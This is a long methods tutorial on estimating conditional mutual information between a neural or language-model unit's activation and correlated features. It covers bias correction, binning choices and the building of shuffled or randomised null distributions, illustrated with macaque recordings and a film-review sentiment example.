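Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommend a different method with a similar name, a "shuffling" estimator for responses that consist of several numbers, such as the activity of several neurons. It shuffles each number separately among trials with the same stimulus and uses the result to cancel most of the bias. Combined with another correction, it needs only as many trials per stimulus as there are possible responses.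 Applying it to a single unit would mean treating A and B as the two parts of the response and R as the stimulus. But according to Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, the method works well when the parts are weakly correlated, which A and B are not.

The *Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek (NSB) estimator* replaces the plug-in estimate instead of adjusting it. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts from a prior, which specifies how plausible each probability distribution is before any data come in. Priors that seem neutral about probabilities often strongly favor certain entropies. When a variable has many possible values, nearly all the distributions drawn from such a prior have almost the same entropy, and a small sample can't shift the estimate far from that value. NSB mixes many of these priors in proportions that make all entropies about equally likely in advance.

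The data then affect the estimate mainly through repeated values (coincidences). In a group of 23 people, two are reasonably likely to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. Someone who didn't know the length of the year could estimate it from the number of shared birthdays in a fairly small group. In *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck tested NSB on simulated neural activity with a true entropy of 13.57 bits. Its estimate was correct to within its own error bar from about 100 samples, whereas extrapolation needed about 10,000. They also applied NSB to a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly rotated outdoors among bushes, and the estimates stayed stable as the sample grew.

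NSB gives an error bar with every estimate, which the other methods don't. It is slower, and it can underestimate the entropy when a distribution has an unusually long tail of rare values. It also estimates entropies, and the CMI combines four of them:

I(R;B|A) = H(R,A) + H(A,B) − H(A) − H(R,A,B)

An error that is small relative to each entropy may be large relative to the CMI. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri therefore advise validating any correction on information values as well as entropies. NSB's advantage is greatest when the possible values far outnumber the samples, which may not be the case for one unit and two binned features.

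A corrected estimate can be negative when the true value is near zero. Reporting the negative value is better than replacing it with zero, which would bias any average over units upward again.

### Choosing the bins

All of these corrections need discrete values, but a unit's activation is usually a continuous number. If a researcher doesn't bin the activations, all 1,000 will probably be different, so each will correspond to a single review. As Panzeri and Treves explain, the plug-in estimate is then the entropy of the other variable. In the film example, I(R;B) would be estimated at 1 bit and the CMI at 0.469 bits for every unit, even one that produces pure noise.

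Ince and colleagues set the boundaries so that each bin contains about the same number of inputs. Bins of equal width would often be nearly empty at the extremes. Equally filled bins depend only on the rank order of the activations, so outliers have little influence and any increasing transformation of the activation leaves the result unchanged. Magri and colleagues add that such bins give the highest response entropy possible for n_R bins. That entropy is known in advance to be log₂ n_R, so estimating it introduces no bias.

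More bins capture more detail but leave fewer inputs in each. To choose a number, a researcher can add bins and track how the corrected information changes. Ince and colleagues did this with simulated responses to eight levels of contrast, using 3,460 trials per level. The corrected value rose at first and then stayed flat over a wide range of bin numbers. Any number of bins on this plateau gives an accurate estimate. The uncorrected value has no plateau because each added bin increases its bias.

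The best number of bins for estimating the information differs from the best number for detecting it. In the same simulation, two activation bins gave the most statistical power (the highest chance of detecting a real effect). Two bins already captured a large fraction of the information on the plateau, and further bins mostly added noise. Ince and colleagues recommend using the smallest number of bins that preserves a large fraction of the information, and checking that the result holds for other numbers. They used four bins for their own recordings.

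The check matters because using two bins can hide an effect completely. Suppose a unit's activation is medium for reviews without a negation word and either very low or very high for reviews with one. If the researcher splits the activations at the median, half the reviews of each kind will fall on each side. Using three bins would separate the medium activations from the very low and very high ones.

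This advice applies to the activation, not to A. Coarse bins for A also reduce the bias, but they can create false evidence that the unit encodes B, because B may still be correlated with A within a bin.

### Estimators without bins

The *Gaussian copula* estimator replaces each variable's values with their ranks, and then replaces the ranks with the corresponding values of a normal distribution. It treats the transformed variables as jointly Gaussian, so the only quantity needed is ρ, the partial correlation of R and B given A:

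I(R;B|A) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

This takes very little computing time and requires estimating only one relationship instead of a table of 256 probabilities. When R and B are independent at fixed A, the bias is about 1/(2N ln 2), or 0.0007 bits at N = 1,000, compared with 0.121 bits for the binned estimate.

The Gaussian assumption can work well. Magri and colleagues applied a Gaussian method without the rank step to recordings from the macaque visual cortex, after taking the cube root of the signal's power to make its distribution more Gaussian. Their estimates were almost identical to those made with eight bins (correlation 0.99). But Lorenz and colleagues found that a Gaussian method gave extremely low information values for two of their three sets of single-neuron recordings.

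The copula estimator relies on a partial correlation, so it can miss a real dependence on B, as it would for the mixed unit. It can also miss the dependence on A, which is worse because it produces a false positive. Suppose a unit's response R depends only on how strongly a reviewer feels, whether the feeling is good or bad. A is sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, and B is the number of exclamation marks, which also depends only on the strength of feeling. Strength is the absolute value of A, so the true CMI is zero. But if good and bad reviews are equally common, neither R nor B correlates with A itself. The partial correlation between R and B then equals their ordinary correlation, and the estimator counts all of it as information beyond A.

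*Nearest-neighbour* estimators avoid assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri suggest them, among other methods, for cases where both variables are continuous. The conditional version treats each input as a point with coordinates R, A and B, usually after rescaling them to comparable ranges. For each point, one finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3 and the distance is the largest of the three coordinate differences. One then counts how many other points are closer than this when only some coordinates matter: c_RA for R and A, c_AB for A and B, and c_A for A alone. The estimate in bits is

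I(R;B|A) ≈ [ ψ(k) + mean( ψ(c_A + 1) − ψ(c_RA + 1) − ψ(c_AB + 1) ) ] / ln 2

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If R and B are related at fixed A, points that are close in all three coordinates are more common than the separate counts would predict, which makes the estimate positive.

Given enough data, this method would give a value near zero in the exclamation-mark example. It is slower than the copula method. It also needs many more inputs, because it assumes that points are spread evenly within each neighbourhood. If the data are sparse or the relationship is very tight, the neighbourhoods are too wide to capture its details, and the estimate is usually too low. For activations with many dimensions, some estimators train a neural network.

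### Exact zeros

Many artificial networks pass activations through a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit may therefore be exactly zero on most inputs, and sparse autoencoders are designed to have units that are usually zero.

If a unit is zero on 98% of inputs, its activations can't be divided into equally filled bins without splitting identical values arbitrarily. It is more sensible to give zero its own bin and divide the positive activations into equally filled bins if there are enough of them. In 1,000 inputs, this unit has only 20 positive activations. If each of the two features has eight bins, those 20 inputs can cover at most 20 of the 64 combinations, so even an on/off split of the unit's activations leaves most combinations with no active inputs. The first-order formula isn't reliable here, and the researcher has to collect more active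 inputs or use fewer feature bins.

A sparse unit's information values are also small by nature. If a unit is active on 2% of inputs, its on/off state has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so that state can carry at most 0.14 bits of information about any variable.

Zeros cause trouble for the other estimators too. The copula method needs a rank for each value, but 980 inputs share the same one. Nearest-neighbour methods find many points with identical activations, and adding a little noise to separate them gives the ties an arbitrary order. One solution is to split the information into two parts. Let Z be 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Since R determines Z,

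I(R;B|A) = I(Z;B|A) + I(R;B|A,Z)

The first part requires only a yes/no variable for whether the unit is on. The second part comes only from inputs that turn the unit on, where its activation is continuous.

### Infinite information

A neuron's response varies across presentations of the same stimulus, but most trained networks always give the same activation for the same input. If that activation is a strictly increasing function of a continuous feature, it determines the feature exactly, so the mutual information between them is infinite.

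This caused confusion in deep learning research. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided activations into bins to estimate the information that each layer had about the network's input. Their estimates fell during part of training, which they interpreted as the layers compressing the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the true information could not have fallen. If the activation functions are strictly increasing, the information is infinite for continuous inputs and, except for rare settings of the weights, constant for a fixed set of inputs. When they used smaller bins on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, the estimates approached 12 bits, the entropy of a uniform choice among its 4,096 inputs.

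The binned values changed because activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together during training, so more of them fell into the same bin. *Shannon observables* (2025) likewise concludes that such estimates can at most measure geometric clustering.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron as part of the network's normal operation. A small amount of noise did little harm. A network that classified handwritten digits made 50 errors on average without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but about 2,200 at a level of 0.5. Noise that a network already uses can have the same effect. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that information is finite in networks that have common smooth activation functions and use continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random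 numbers. An earlier proof covered ReLU networks.

The problem is less severe in tests of single units. If B is a yes/no property, the CMI can't exceed H(B|A), which is at most 1 bit. Even with a continuous B, other properties of the input usually affect the activation and act as noise. But if R = A + 0.01B exactly, and both features are continuous, someone who knows A can calculate B from R. The CMI is then infinite, although B hardly changes the activation. Researchers can still correctly say that the CMI is above zero, but its size is meaningless until they choose a bin width or a noise level, and they should report that choice with any value they publish.

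### Why synergy is the most biased part

In a July 2026 paper in *Patterns*, Lorenz and colleagues studied how limited sampling biases partial information decomposition. They simulated pairs of neurons responding to a stimulus, with known amounts of redundant, unique and synergistic information, and compared the plug-in estimates with the true values.

With S bins for the target (their stimulus, here R) and K for each source (their neurons, here A and B), the bias of synergy grew in proportion to S × K²/N, while the bias of redundancy grew at most as S × K/N. The bias of synergy grew faster because synergy depends on the joint distribution of all three variables, which have S × K² possible combinations of values. Redundancy, under the definitions they tested, depends only on the relationship between the target and each source separately, which takes far less data to estimate.

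Lorenz and colleagues found a large difference in real recordings of neuron pairs from mouse auditory cortex, mouse hippocampus and the auditory cortex of a macaque. Their plug-in estimates of synergy exceeded the corrected values by about 60%, 200% and 800% respectively, while redundancy hardly changed. In both auditory datasets, synergy appeared larger than redundancy until they corrected for bias.

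They also used recordings of people's brain activity from before a stimulus appeared, when the activity could not carry information about the stimulus. The plug-in method still estimated considerable information, much of it synergistic, and the corrections removed it.

Lorenz and colleagues tested quadratic extrapolation and subtraction of the shuffle mean. With adequate samples, extrapolation usually left synergy slightly too high and subtraction slightly too low, so together they give a rough range for the true value, though this isn't guaranteed. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted average of the two, called the merged correction. Its weights come from simulations and favor subtraction when there is little information and extrapolation when there is more. With 512 samples and the same number of bins for each variable, the merged correction stayed accurate up to six bins, while uncorrected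 estimates had small errors only with two.

Their rule of thumb for adequate sampling is N > 4 × S × K² for binned data. For Gaussian estimates it is N > 12d, where d is the number of dimensions of each source and of the target. With four activation bins (S = 4) and eight bins for each feature (K = 8), the first rule requires more than 1,024 inputs, so the example with N = 1,000 falls just short. The rule applies only to *corrected* estimates. All three sets of recordings from pairs of neurons satisfied it, and their uncorrected synergy estimates were still far too high.

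The CMI includes the synergy, the most biased part of the decomposition, while I(R;B) includes the redundancy, the least biased part. Comparing the two without correction therefore favours the conclusion that B adds information beyond A. For a unit that encodes only A, the difference I(R;B|A) − I(R;B) is zero or negative. With 1,000 inputs and the bins above, sampling bias alone raises this difference by about 0.106 bits, so mild redundancy between the features can look like synergy.

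## Building the shuffled null distribution

Because of limited-sampling bias, even the sentiment unit will almost always have a positive estimated CMI with negation. Shuffling B within each stratum of A shows how large such estimates tend to be when the true CMI is zero.

### Shuffling within strata

1. Sort the inputs into strata, one for each value or bin of A.
2. Calculate the plug-in CMI from the real data.
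3. Within each stratum, randomly reorder the values of B among the inputs. Leave A and R where they are.
4. Calculate the plug-in CMI again, with the same bins.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as large as the observed value) / (1 + number of shuffles).

In the film-review example, 450 of the 500 negative reviews have the label "contains a negation word" and 50 don't. Each shuffle randomly reassigns the labels among these 500 reviews, and does the same separately for the other reviews. This preserves the link between sentiment and negation, because 450 negative reviews still have the label. It also preserves the link between sentiment and the unit, because the unit's states don't change. The shuffle removes only the link between negation and the unit among reviews with the same sentiment.

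If R and B are independent at fixed A, every order of the B values within a stratum is equally likely. The real CMI then comes from the same distribution as the shuffled CMIs, so it has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the same test by treating each stratum as a separate population, in which an ordinary shuffle is valid. Łazecka, Kołodziejek and Mielniczuk (2022) proved in *Analysis of Conditional Randomisation and Permutation schemes* that the p-value in step 6 is valid at any sample size and for any test statistic.

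The ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value count the real data as one of the possible orderings. Without them, p would be zero whenever no shuffle reached the real value, which would overstate the evidence. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + number of shuffles), so a researcher needs at least 999 shuffles to reach p = 0.001.

The guarantee covers only false positives. If every input in a stratum has the same value of B, shuffling changes nothing there, so the stratum contributes no evidence. If sentiment and negation agreed in 99% of the 1,000 reviews, they would differ in only ten, and the test would depend on how the unit responds to those ten.

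### Shuffling across all samples

Shuffling B across the whole dataset is simpler, but it also destroys the link between A and B. The null hypothesis is then that B is independent of A and R jointly. For the film reviews, this hypothesis is false whatever the unit does, because negation words are more common in negative reviews.

How much this matters depends on the test statistic. With I(R;B), the test wrongly flags the sentiment unit by a wide margin, as the 10,000 shuffles in the first section showed. Regressing the unit's state on sentiment and negation, then testing the negation coefficient, also gives false positives. Because the two features agree in 90% of reviews, their effects are hard to separate, and the coefficient's standard deviation across samples is 1.67 times what it would be if they were unrelated. A full shuffle makes them unrelated, so the null distribution is too narrow.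 A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag the sentiment unit in about 24% of samples.

Dividing each coefficient, whether from the real data or a shuffle, by its own standard error puts them all on the same scale. Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, show that this makes the full shuffle valid in large samples for several statistics built from residuals. The result requires, among other conditions, a correct model of how the average outcome depends on the correlated features, and it doesn't cover the plug-in CMI.

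With CMI, the null distribution can be too wide instead. Ince and colleagues point out that when A and B are strongly correlated, many combinations of their values never occur, but a full shuffle produces them. The shuffled data then have more cells to estimate than the real data, which increases the bias and spread of the CMI estimates. This makes almost no difference for the film reviews, because all four combinations already occur. But suppose the unit has four activation bins, each feature has eight, and only three values of B occur in each stratum. With 1,000 inputs, the threshold for p = 0.05 is about 0.047 bits under the within-stratum shuffle and 0.144 under the full shuffle. A unit with a true CMI of 0.08 bits would have an estimate of around 0.115, which would usually exceed the within-stratum threshold but not the full-shuffle threshold.

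### The chi-square test

With enough data, a researcher can skip the shuffles. If R and B are independent at fixed A, the plug-in CMI multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with

n_A (n_R − 1)(n_B − 1) degrees of freedom.

In a single stratum, the scaled information between R and B follows a chi-square distribution with (n_R − 1)(n_B − 1) degrees of freedom. The scaled CMI is the sum of these values over the strata, and a sum of independent chi-square variables is also chi-square, with their degrees of freedom added together. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so dividing the total degrees of freedom by 2N ln 2 gives the centre of the null distribution for the CMI, which is exactly the first-order bias formula.

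The film example has two strata and yes/no variables, so there are 2 degrees of freedom. With 1,000 reviews, the thresholds are 0.0043 bits for p = 0.05 and 0.0100 bits for p = 0.001. In this special case the p-value has a simple formula:

p = 2^(−N × CMI)

The mixed unit's true CMI is 0.0117 bits. An observed CMI of that size gives p = 0.0003 with 1,000 reviews but p = 0.44 with 100.

If some values never occur in some strata, the formula overestimates the degrees of freedom. Ince and colleagues instead count the values of R and B that occur in each stratum, calculate (values of R − 1)(values of B − 1), and add the results across strata. In the example with three values of B per stratum, this gives 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 degrees of freedom. The formula gives 168, which would repeat the error of the full shuffle.

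The approximation becomes inaccurate when the cells of the table contain too few inputs. Ince and colleagues cite a common rule for chi-square tests that the expected count should be above 1 in every cell and above 5 in at least 80% of cells. They also suggest checking whether the shuffled values match the chi-square curve on subsets of the data of different sizes.

### How much data the tests need

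Ince and colleagues simulated a brain signal modelled on one of their recording sites, using four bins for activation and eight for each of two correlated visual features. The signal depended on one feature in one version and on both in the other. They generated 500 datasets for each version and shuffled each dataset 100 times within strata. They also ran simpler simulations with one feature.

| Test | Inputs per cell | Inputs for 256 cells |
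|---|---|---|
| Within-stratum shuffle, to detect the effect reliably | 4 | 1,024 |
| Chi-square, uncorrelated features | 8 | 2,048 |
| Chi-square, correlated features | 32 | 8,192 |

A cell here is a combination of R, A and B. The first row is a requirement for power, and it depends on the strength of the effect. In the simpler simulations, halving the signal's response to the feature increased the amount of data needed. The chi-square rows are requirements for accuracy, because the test produced too many false positives with fewer inputs.

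Łazecka and colleagues found that the chi-square test can reject the null hypothesis too often or too rarely. They used yes/no variables and 16 strata, giving 64 cells, with a 5% significance level. In three of their four models, the test gave too many false positives, even with five samples per cell. In the fourth, many cells were so improbable that they were nearly always empty, and the test rarely rejected the null. With 20 samples per cell, the test worked fairly well.

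They also tested a method that assumes a chi-square null distribution and estimates its degrees of freedom from the data. The researcher runs 50 within-stratum shuffles, multiplies each CMI by 2N ln 2, and uses the average as the degrees of freedom. This kept false positives at or below 5% with as little as half a sample per cell, and it detected real effects slightly more often than counting the same 50 shuffles. Ince and colleagues had similar success with only five shuffles in their single-feature simulations. The method can also give p-values far below 1/51, the minimum from counting 50 shuffles, which helps when testing thousands of units. But those small p-values are reliable only if the chi-square curve is accurate far into its tail, which 50 shuffles are too few to check.

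Bias correction never increased the power of the tests in Ince and colleagues' simulations, so they recommend testing with uncorrected values and reporting corrected ones as the effect size. When the null hypothesis is true, the real and shuffled values have much the same bias, so it largely cancels when they are compared. An average effect size should include all units, not only the significant ones, because units often pass a threshold partly by luck and averaging only those that pass gives too high a value.

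### The macaque recordings

Ince and colleagues then applied the chi-square test to their 55 macaque recording sites and the three correlated features (contrast, frame-to-frame change and orientation). They averaged the signal and the features over ten-frame windows of the film clips, then sorted the signal into four bins and each feature into eight. Each clip lasted 150–210 seconds, and the monkeys saw it 35–50 times. This gave about 25,500 samples per site, or roughly 100 per cell, well above the 32 that the test needs.

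The CMI was significant at all 55 sites for every pair of features, in both directions (p < 0.001). A site that responded only to contrast could have produced this pattern only by chance or if the test's assumptions were wrong. Each feature also remained significant when Ince and colleagues held the other two fixed, using four bins per feature.

After bias correction, the average CMI was larger than the ordinary information about the same feature in every case. By the balance formula, the features therefore shared more information with each other at a fixed level of the signal than overall. The difference was 22–26%, depending on the pair. Ince and colleagues took this as a sign that the signal encodes the features in a highly synergistic way.

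### Repeated showings and tokens from one document

The chi-square test assumes that the 25,500 samples are independent, but they come from only about 500–700 different windows of film, each shown 35–50 times. Repeating a clip measures the response to each window more precisely but adds no new combinations of contrast and orientation.

This matters because the windows also differ in ways that the three features don't capture, such as colour. Suppose a site responds to contrast and colour but not to orientation. With only about ten windows for each combination of contrast and orientation, the windows with one orientation will by chance be redder than those with another. The site will respond differently to them at every showing, so the test will count this one chance difference as 40 separate pieces of evidence that the site responds to orientation.

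If a stable response to other properties of each window accounts for 10% of the variance in the signal at fixed contrast, then by a rough calculation 40 showings multiply the average CMI under the null hypothesis by about 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. This would raise the average from 0.005 bits to 0.023, well above the chi-square threshold of about 0.0065 bits for p = 0.001. The usual bias correction would remove only 0.005 bits. Ordinary information about orientation would rise by only about 0.002 bits, because it involves far fewer cells, so repeated showings could also explain some of the excess of CMI over ordinary information.

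Ince and colleagues compared the chi-square curve with 400 shuffles and found excellent agreement. But shuffling individual samples also assumes that the samples are independent, so the shuffles would agree with the curve even if that assumption were false. Their ten-frame window, chosen to match the time over which the features stay similar, reduces the dependence between neighbouring windows but not between repeats of one window.

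Whether the samples count as independent depends on the claim. If the claim is that responses to *these clips* differ with orientation (B) at fixed contrast (A), each showing is a separate measurement, and the result is strong. A claim about films in general needs a null distribution that treats the window as the unit of sampling. To build this distribution, the researcher gives each window one value of B, shuffles these values among windows in the same stratum of A, and applies each window's new value to all its showings.

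Tokens from one document raise the same problem for language models. *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a LessWrong post, lists independence among observations as a general assumption of significance tests. Suppose the film-review researcher records the unit at each of 200 tokens per review instead of once. N rises from 1,000 to 200,000, and the threshold for p = 0.05 falls from 0.0043 bits to 0.00002 bits. But there are still only 1,000 reviews, and each has only one value for sentiment and one for the presence of a negation word. If the unit also responds to another feature, such as the film's genre, a small chance imbalance in genre between the groups will easily push the result above the new threshold.

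The remedy is to shuffle the negation labels among reviews with the same sentiment while keeping each review's tokens together, which works because sentiment is constant within a review. If A changes from token to token, swapping the B values of two whole documents would break the link between A and B. In that case, the researcher can take one token from each document and use the ordinary within-stratum shuffle, but this discards most of the data.

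### Data with an order in time

Samples from a single long recording may depend on one another even if no input repeats. In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported, as satire, that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* uses this case to explain how two unrelated quantities that both change slowly can seem related. For example, an electrode may drift away from a neuron after the first 100 trials. If the stimulus happened to appear mostly on the left during those trials, the neuron will seem to prefer the left.

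Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. A standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, tested mutual information on human brain scans using a chi-square test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, and found actual rates above 80%.

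Cliff and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of *effective sample size*. For an ordinary correlation between two unrelated series, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + 2 Σ r_R(u) r_B(u)

where r_R(u) and r_B(u) are the correlations of each series with itself u steps later (for long recordings). If both correlations are 0.9 at one step and decay geometrically, the factor is 9.5, so 1,000 samples are worth about 105. If either series has no correlation with its own past, the factor is 1 and there is no loss.

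A within-stratum shuffle scatters B's values in time, which removes B's drift and makes the null distribution too narrow. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of building a null distribution, using brain recordings from 121 people who listened to a story. Random shuffling gave by far the narrowest distribution.

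One alternative is a *circular shift*, which moves the whole B series by a random amount and wraps the end around to the beginning. This preserves the slow changes in B. But a small shift leaves B almost where it was, so the recording has to be much longer than the time over which B stays similar to itself. The loudness contour of speech stays similar to itself for about 2.5 seconds, and Geirnaert and colleagues calculate that 100 independent shifts would require more than four minutes of speech. B also has to be *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. In Harris's simulations of drifting signals, circular shifts gave false-positive rates of up to 100%.

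Harris's *linear shift* test avoids the wrap-around. It compares the middle section of one series with the simultaneous section of the other and with sections shifted by up to, say, 19 steps each way. The strict version rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level only if the simultaneous pair is more strongly related than all 38 shifted pairs. It requires only one of the two series to be stationary, and it gave false positives in 2.7% and 2.9% of simulations. A language model's activations may not be stationary, for instance if a unit is more active near the start of every document.

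Neither kind of shift accounts for correlated features. Shifting B alone breaks its link with A, just as a full shuffle does. Shifting A and B together preserves that link but breaks the one between A and R, so the sentiment unit would fail the test. Shifting B alone is safe when B is independent of A, but then the researcher doesn't need a conditional test.

*Block shuffles* cut the data into blocks, such as trials, documents or recording sessions, and exchange the B values of whole blocks. They are valid if the blocks are independent and interchangeable. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) points out that shuffling trials also tests this assumption, so a low p-value may mean only that conditions changed between trials. Five sessions allow 120 possible pairings, so p can't fall below 1/120. A block shuffle preserves the A–B relation only if the exchanged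 blocks have the same sequence of A values, which is rare in natural data.

*A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (Harris, 2021) proposes a way around this for repeated sessions. To compare sessions 1 and 2, the test linearly regresses R from session 1 on the A series of both sessions and keeps the residual. It then checks whether the residual is more closely related to B from session 1 than to B from session 2. After repeating this for all pairs, it applies a t-test across sessions. In Harris's example, removing only session 1's A series produced a spurious negative correlation. The test allows any drift within a session, but it needs independent sessions and assumes that A affects R linearly.

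### Randomising from a known design

If the experimenter generated B at random by a known rule, that rule provides a more reliable null distribution. The researcher uses it to generate new B sequences for the entire session, which Harris calls *pseudosessions*, and recalculates the statistic for each one with the real R. Drift in R doesn't invalidate the test, because the test relies only on knowing how B was generated. To test CMI, the researcher has to draw each new sequence from the distribution of B *given A*, to preserve the dependence between A and B.

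Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, show how to do this when A depends partly on what the subject does. In their simulated task, a stimulus appears on the left or the right. One side has an 80% probability, and which side that is changes from time to time. The subject chooses a side and gets a reward with 80% probability if the choice matches the stimulus and 20% if it doesn't. A subject who can't see the stimulus can still learn from the rewards which side is more common, so the choices will be related to the stimuli, but only through the rewards. In the terms used here, the choice is R, the stimulus is B, and A consists of the currently more common side and the reward.

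Harris and Miller redraw each stimulus with the probability it has given which side is more common, the subject's choice and the reward. If the left is more common and the subject chose left and got a reward, the stimulus was on the left with 94% probability. Without a reward, the probability is 50%. A test using these redrawn stimuli wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 41 of 1,000 simulations of a subject who couldn't see the stimulus, and correctly rejected it in 948 of 1,000 for one who could. When they redrew each stimulus using only the more common side, ignoring the reward, a test of the relationship between each stimulus and the *next* choice gave 303 false positives in 1,000.

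The method fails if a correct choice always earns a reward and a wrong one never does. The choice and the reward then determine the stimulus, so every redrawn sequence is identical to the original.

| Null distribution | Valid when | Keeps the A–B relation? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle B within strata | Samples are independent | Yes |
| Shuffle B by document or film window, within strata | Documents or windows are independent, and A is constant within each | Yes |
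| Circular shift of B | B is stationary, independent of A, and the recording is long | No |
| Block shuffle of B | Blocks are independent and interchangeable, and B is independent of A | Only if exchanged blocks match in A |
| Redraw B from the known design, given A | The researcher knows the rule that generated B | Yes |

Researchers who write their own inputs for a language model can set the label probabilities themselves. For example, a program could add a negation word to each negative review with a probability of 90% and to each of the others with a probability of 10%, then redraw the labels with the same probabilities to get the null distribution. If the reviews are independent, redrawing has little advantage over the within-stratum shuffle. Łazecka and colleagues compared the two methods and found that knowing the probabilities increased power only with about two samples per cell or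 fewer.

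## When the correlated feature is continuous, badly measured or incomplete

The within-stratum shuffle controls false positives only for the hypothesis that R and B are independent among inputs with the same *recorded* value of A. Researchers usually care about the underlying property, which the record may not capture fully. If the record contains errors, a bin combines different values of A, or the unit also responds to something nobody recorded, then part of what the unit responds to still varies within a stratum, and B may correlate with that part.

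Such incomplete conditioning can produce false positives in any conditional test, and few measurements are accurate enough to rule it out. Researchers set the rate of chance false positives in advance, at 5% for example, but that limit doesn't cover false positives from incomplete conditioning. These come from a real dependence left in the data, so a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

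### Noisy labels

Suppose an annotator labels the 1,000 film reviews by sentiment and gets 10% of the labels wrong at random. Of the 500 reviews labelled negative, 450 really are negative and 50 are not.

| Reviews labelled negative | Truly negative | Not negative | Unit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 405 | 5 | 365 |
| Without one | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Half of the reviews without a negation word are mislabelled, compared with about 1% of those with one. The sentiment unit is therefore on in 50% of the first group and 89% of the second, although it still follows only sentiment. The other 500 reviews are the mirror image. In each stratum, the four combinations of R and B have probabilities of 0.73, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, and R and B each have an entropy of 0.680 bits. Hence

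I(R;B|label) = 0.680 + 0.680 − 1.269 = 0.091 bits

where 1.269 is the joint entropy of R and B. With the true sentiment in place of the label, the value is zero. The threshold for p = 0.05 at N = 1,000 is 0.0043 bits, so the test will reject the null hypothesis with a p-value of around 10⁻²⁷.

Even if the annotator gets only 1% of the labels wrong, the CMI falls only to 0.0028 bits. A test at the 5% level would still flag the sentiment unit in about 40% of samples of 1,000 reviews and in nearly all samples of 10,000. The rate rises with sample size because the test's threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the CMI stays the same.

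Only errors in A have this effect. Errors in B or R make real effects harder to find but don't create false ones. For example, if a program sometimes misses negation words, and its mistakes are unrelated to the unit, R and the recorded B remain independent at fixed sentiment.

A researcher who knows the error rate can allow for it. Two annotators who each make 10% random errors will agree on 82% of reviews, so the researcher can work out the error rate from how often they agree. The researcher can then calculate how strongly the unit and the negation words relate to true sentiment, and that a unit following sentiment alone would show 0.091 bits. This replaces zero as the benchmark. The negation unit would show 0.195 bits, which is clearly higher.

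The researcher could also keep only the reviews on which both annotators agree. This cuts the label error to 1.2% and the sentiment unit's CMI to 0.004 bits. Both remedies assume that the annotators err independently, which is doubtful if, for example, both tend to misread sarcastic reviews.

### False positives from noisy brain signals

Fomins, Sych and Helmchen (2022), in *Conservative significance testing of tripartite statistical relations in multivariate neural data*, measured how often this goes wrong. They simulated a target (here, the unit) and two sources (the two features). In their redundant model, all three are copies of a single variable, so neither source has unique information about the target. In other models, the target copies only one source or equals the XOR of the two.

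Fomins and colleagues then added noise. For binary variables, the *noise fraction* is the probability of replacing a value with a fresh coin flip. They tested four measures at p = 0.01, mostly with 10,000 samples: partial correlation, the BROJA and MMI versions of partial information decomposition, and *variance partitioning*, which measures how much explained variance a regression loses when one term is left out.

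The measures rarely detected unique information in the redundant model when only the target was noisy, but all of them did when the three variables were equally noisy. False positive rates rose to 100% at low noise fractions and stayed there over a broad range. For partial correlation, a noise fraction of 0.001 was enough. When the variables were binary, both versions of the decomposition also showed false synergy. Larger samples didn't help, because the thresholds fell while the false effects stayed about the same size or grew.

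The figure of 0.001 looks implausibly small, but simple algebra explains it. If each pair of variables has correlation ρ, the partial correlation between any two given the third is

(ρ − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²) = ρ / (1 + ρ)

which approaches 0.5 as the noise vanishes. When the recorded A differs from the unit's state, either A or the unit is wrong, and the two are equally likely. If A is wrong, B almost certainly differs from it too. The CMI is less misleading about size, since at this noise level it is only about 0.004 bits, but it would still be significant with 10,000 samples.

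Fomins and colleagues shuffled the target across all samples, which gives the wrong null distribution for a conditional test. But shuffling within strata wouldn't have prevented these false positives, because the true conditional mutual information given the noisy A is positive.

One solution is to use a more conservative null hypothesis. The researcher lists models in which the effect of interest is absent, simulates each one at many noise levels, and finds the value that only 1% of simulations exceed in each case. The highest of these values becomes the threshold for the real data. When all the variables were equally noisy, this threshold eliminated the false positives, but the tests also missed more real effects. Partial correlation began to miss them at a noise fraction of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and one measure of synergy for continuous data no longer detected any.

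For unique information, the method works only if the noise is about equal in all the variables. Fomins and colleagues had to assume this because a noisy A combined with a clean B can produce false effects too large for any useful threshold. The false positives remained in simulations with a noisy conditioning variable and a clean second source. The film reviews also have unequal noise, since annotators make mistakes about sentiment while a program can find negation words almost without error.

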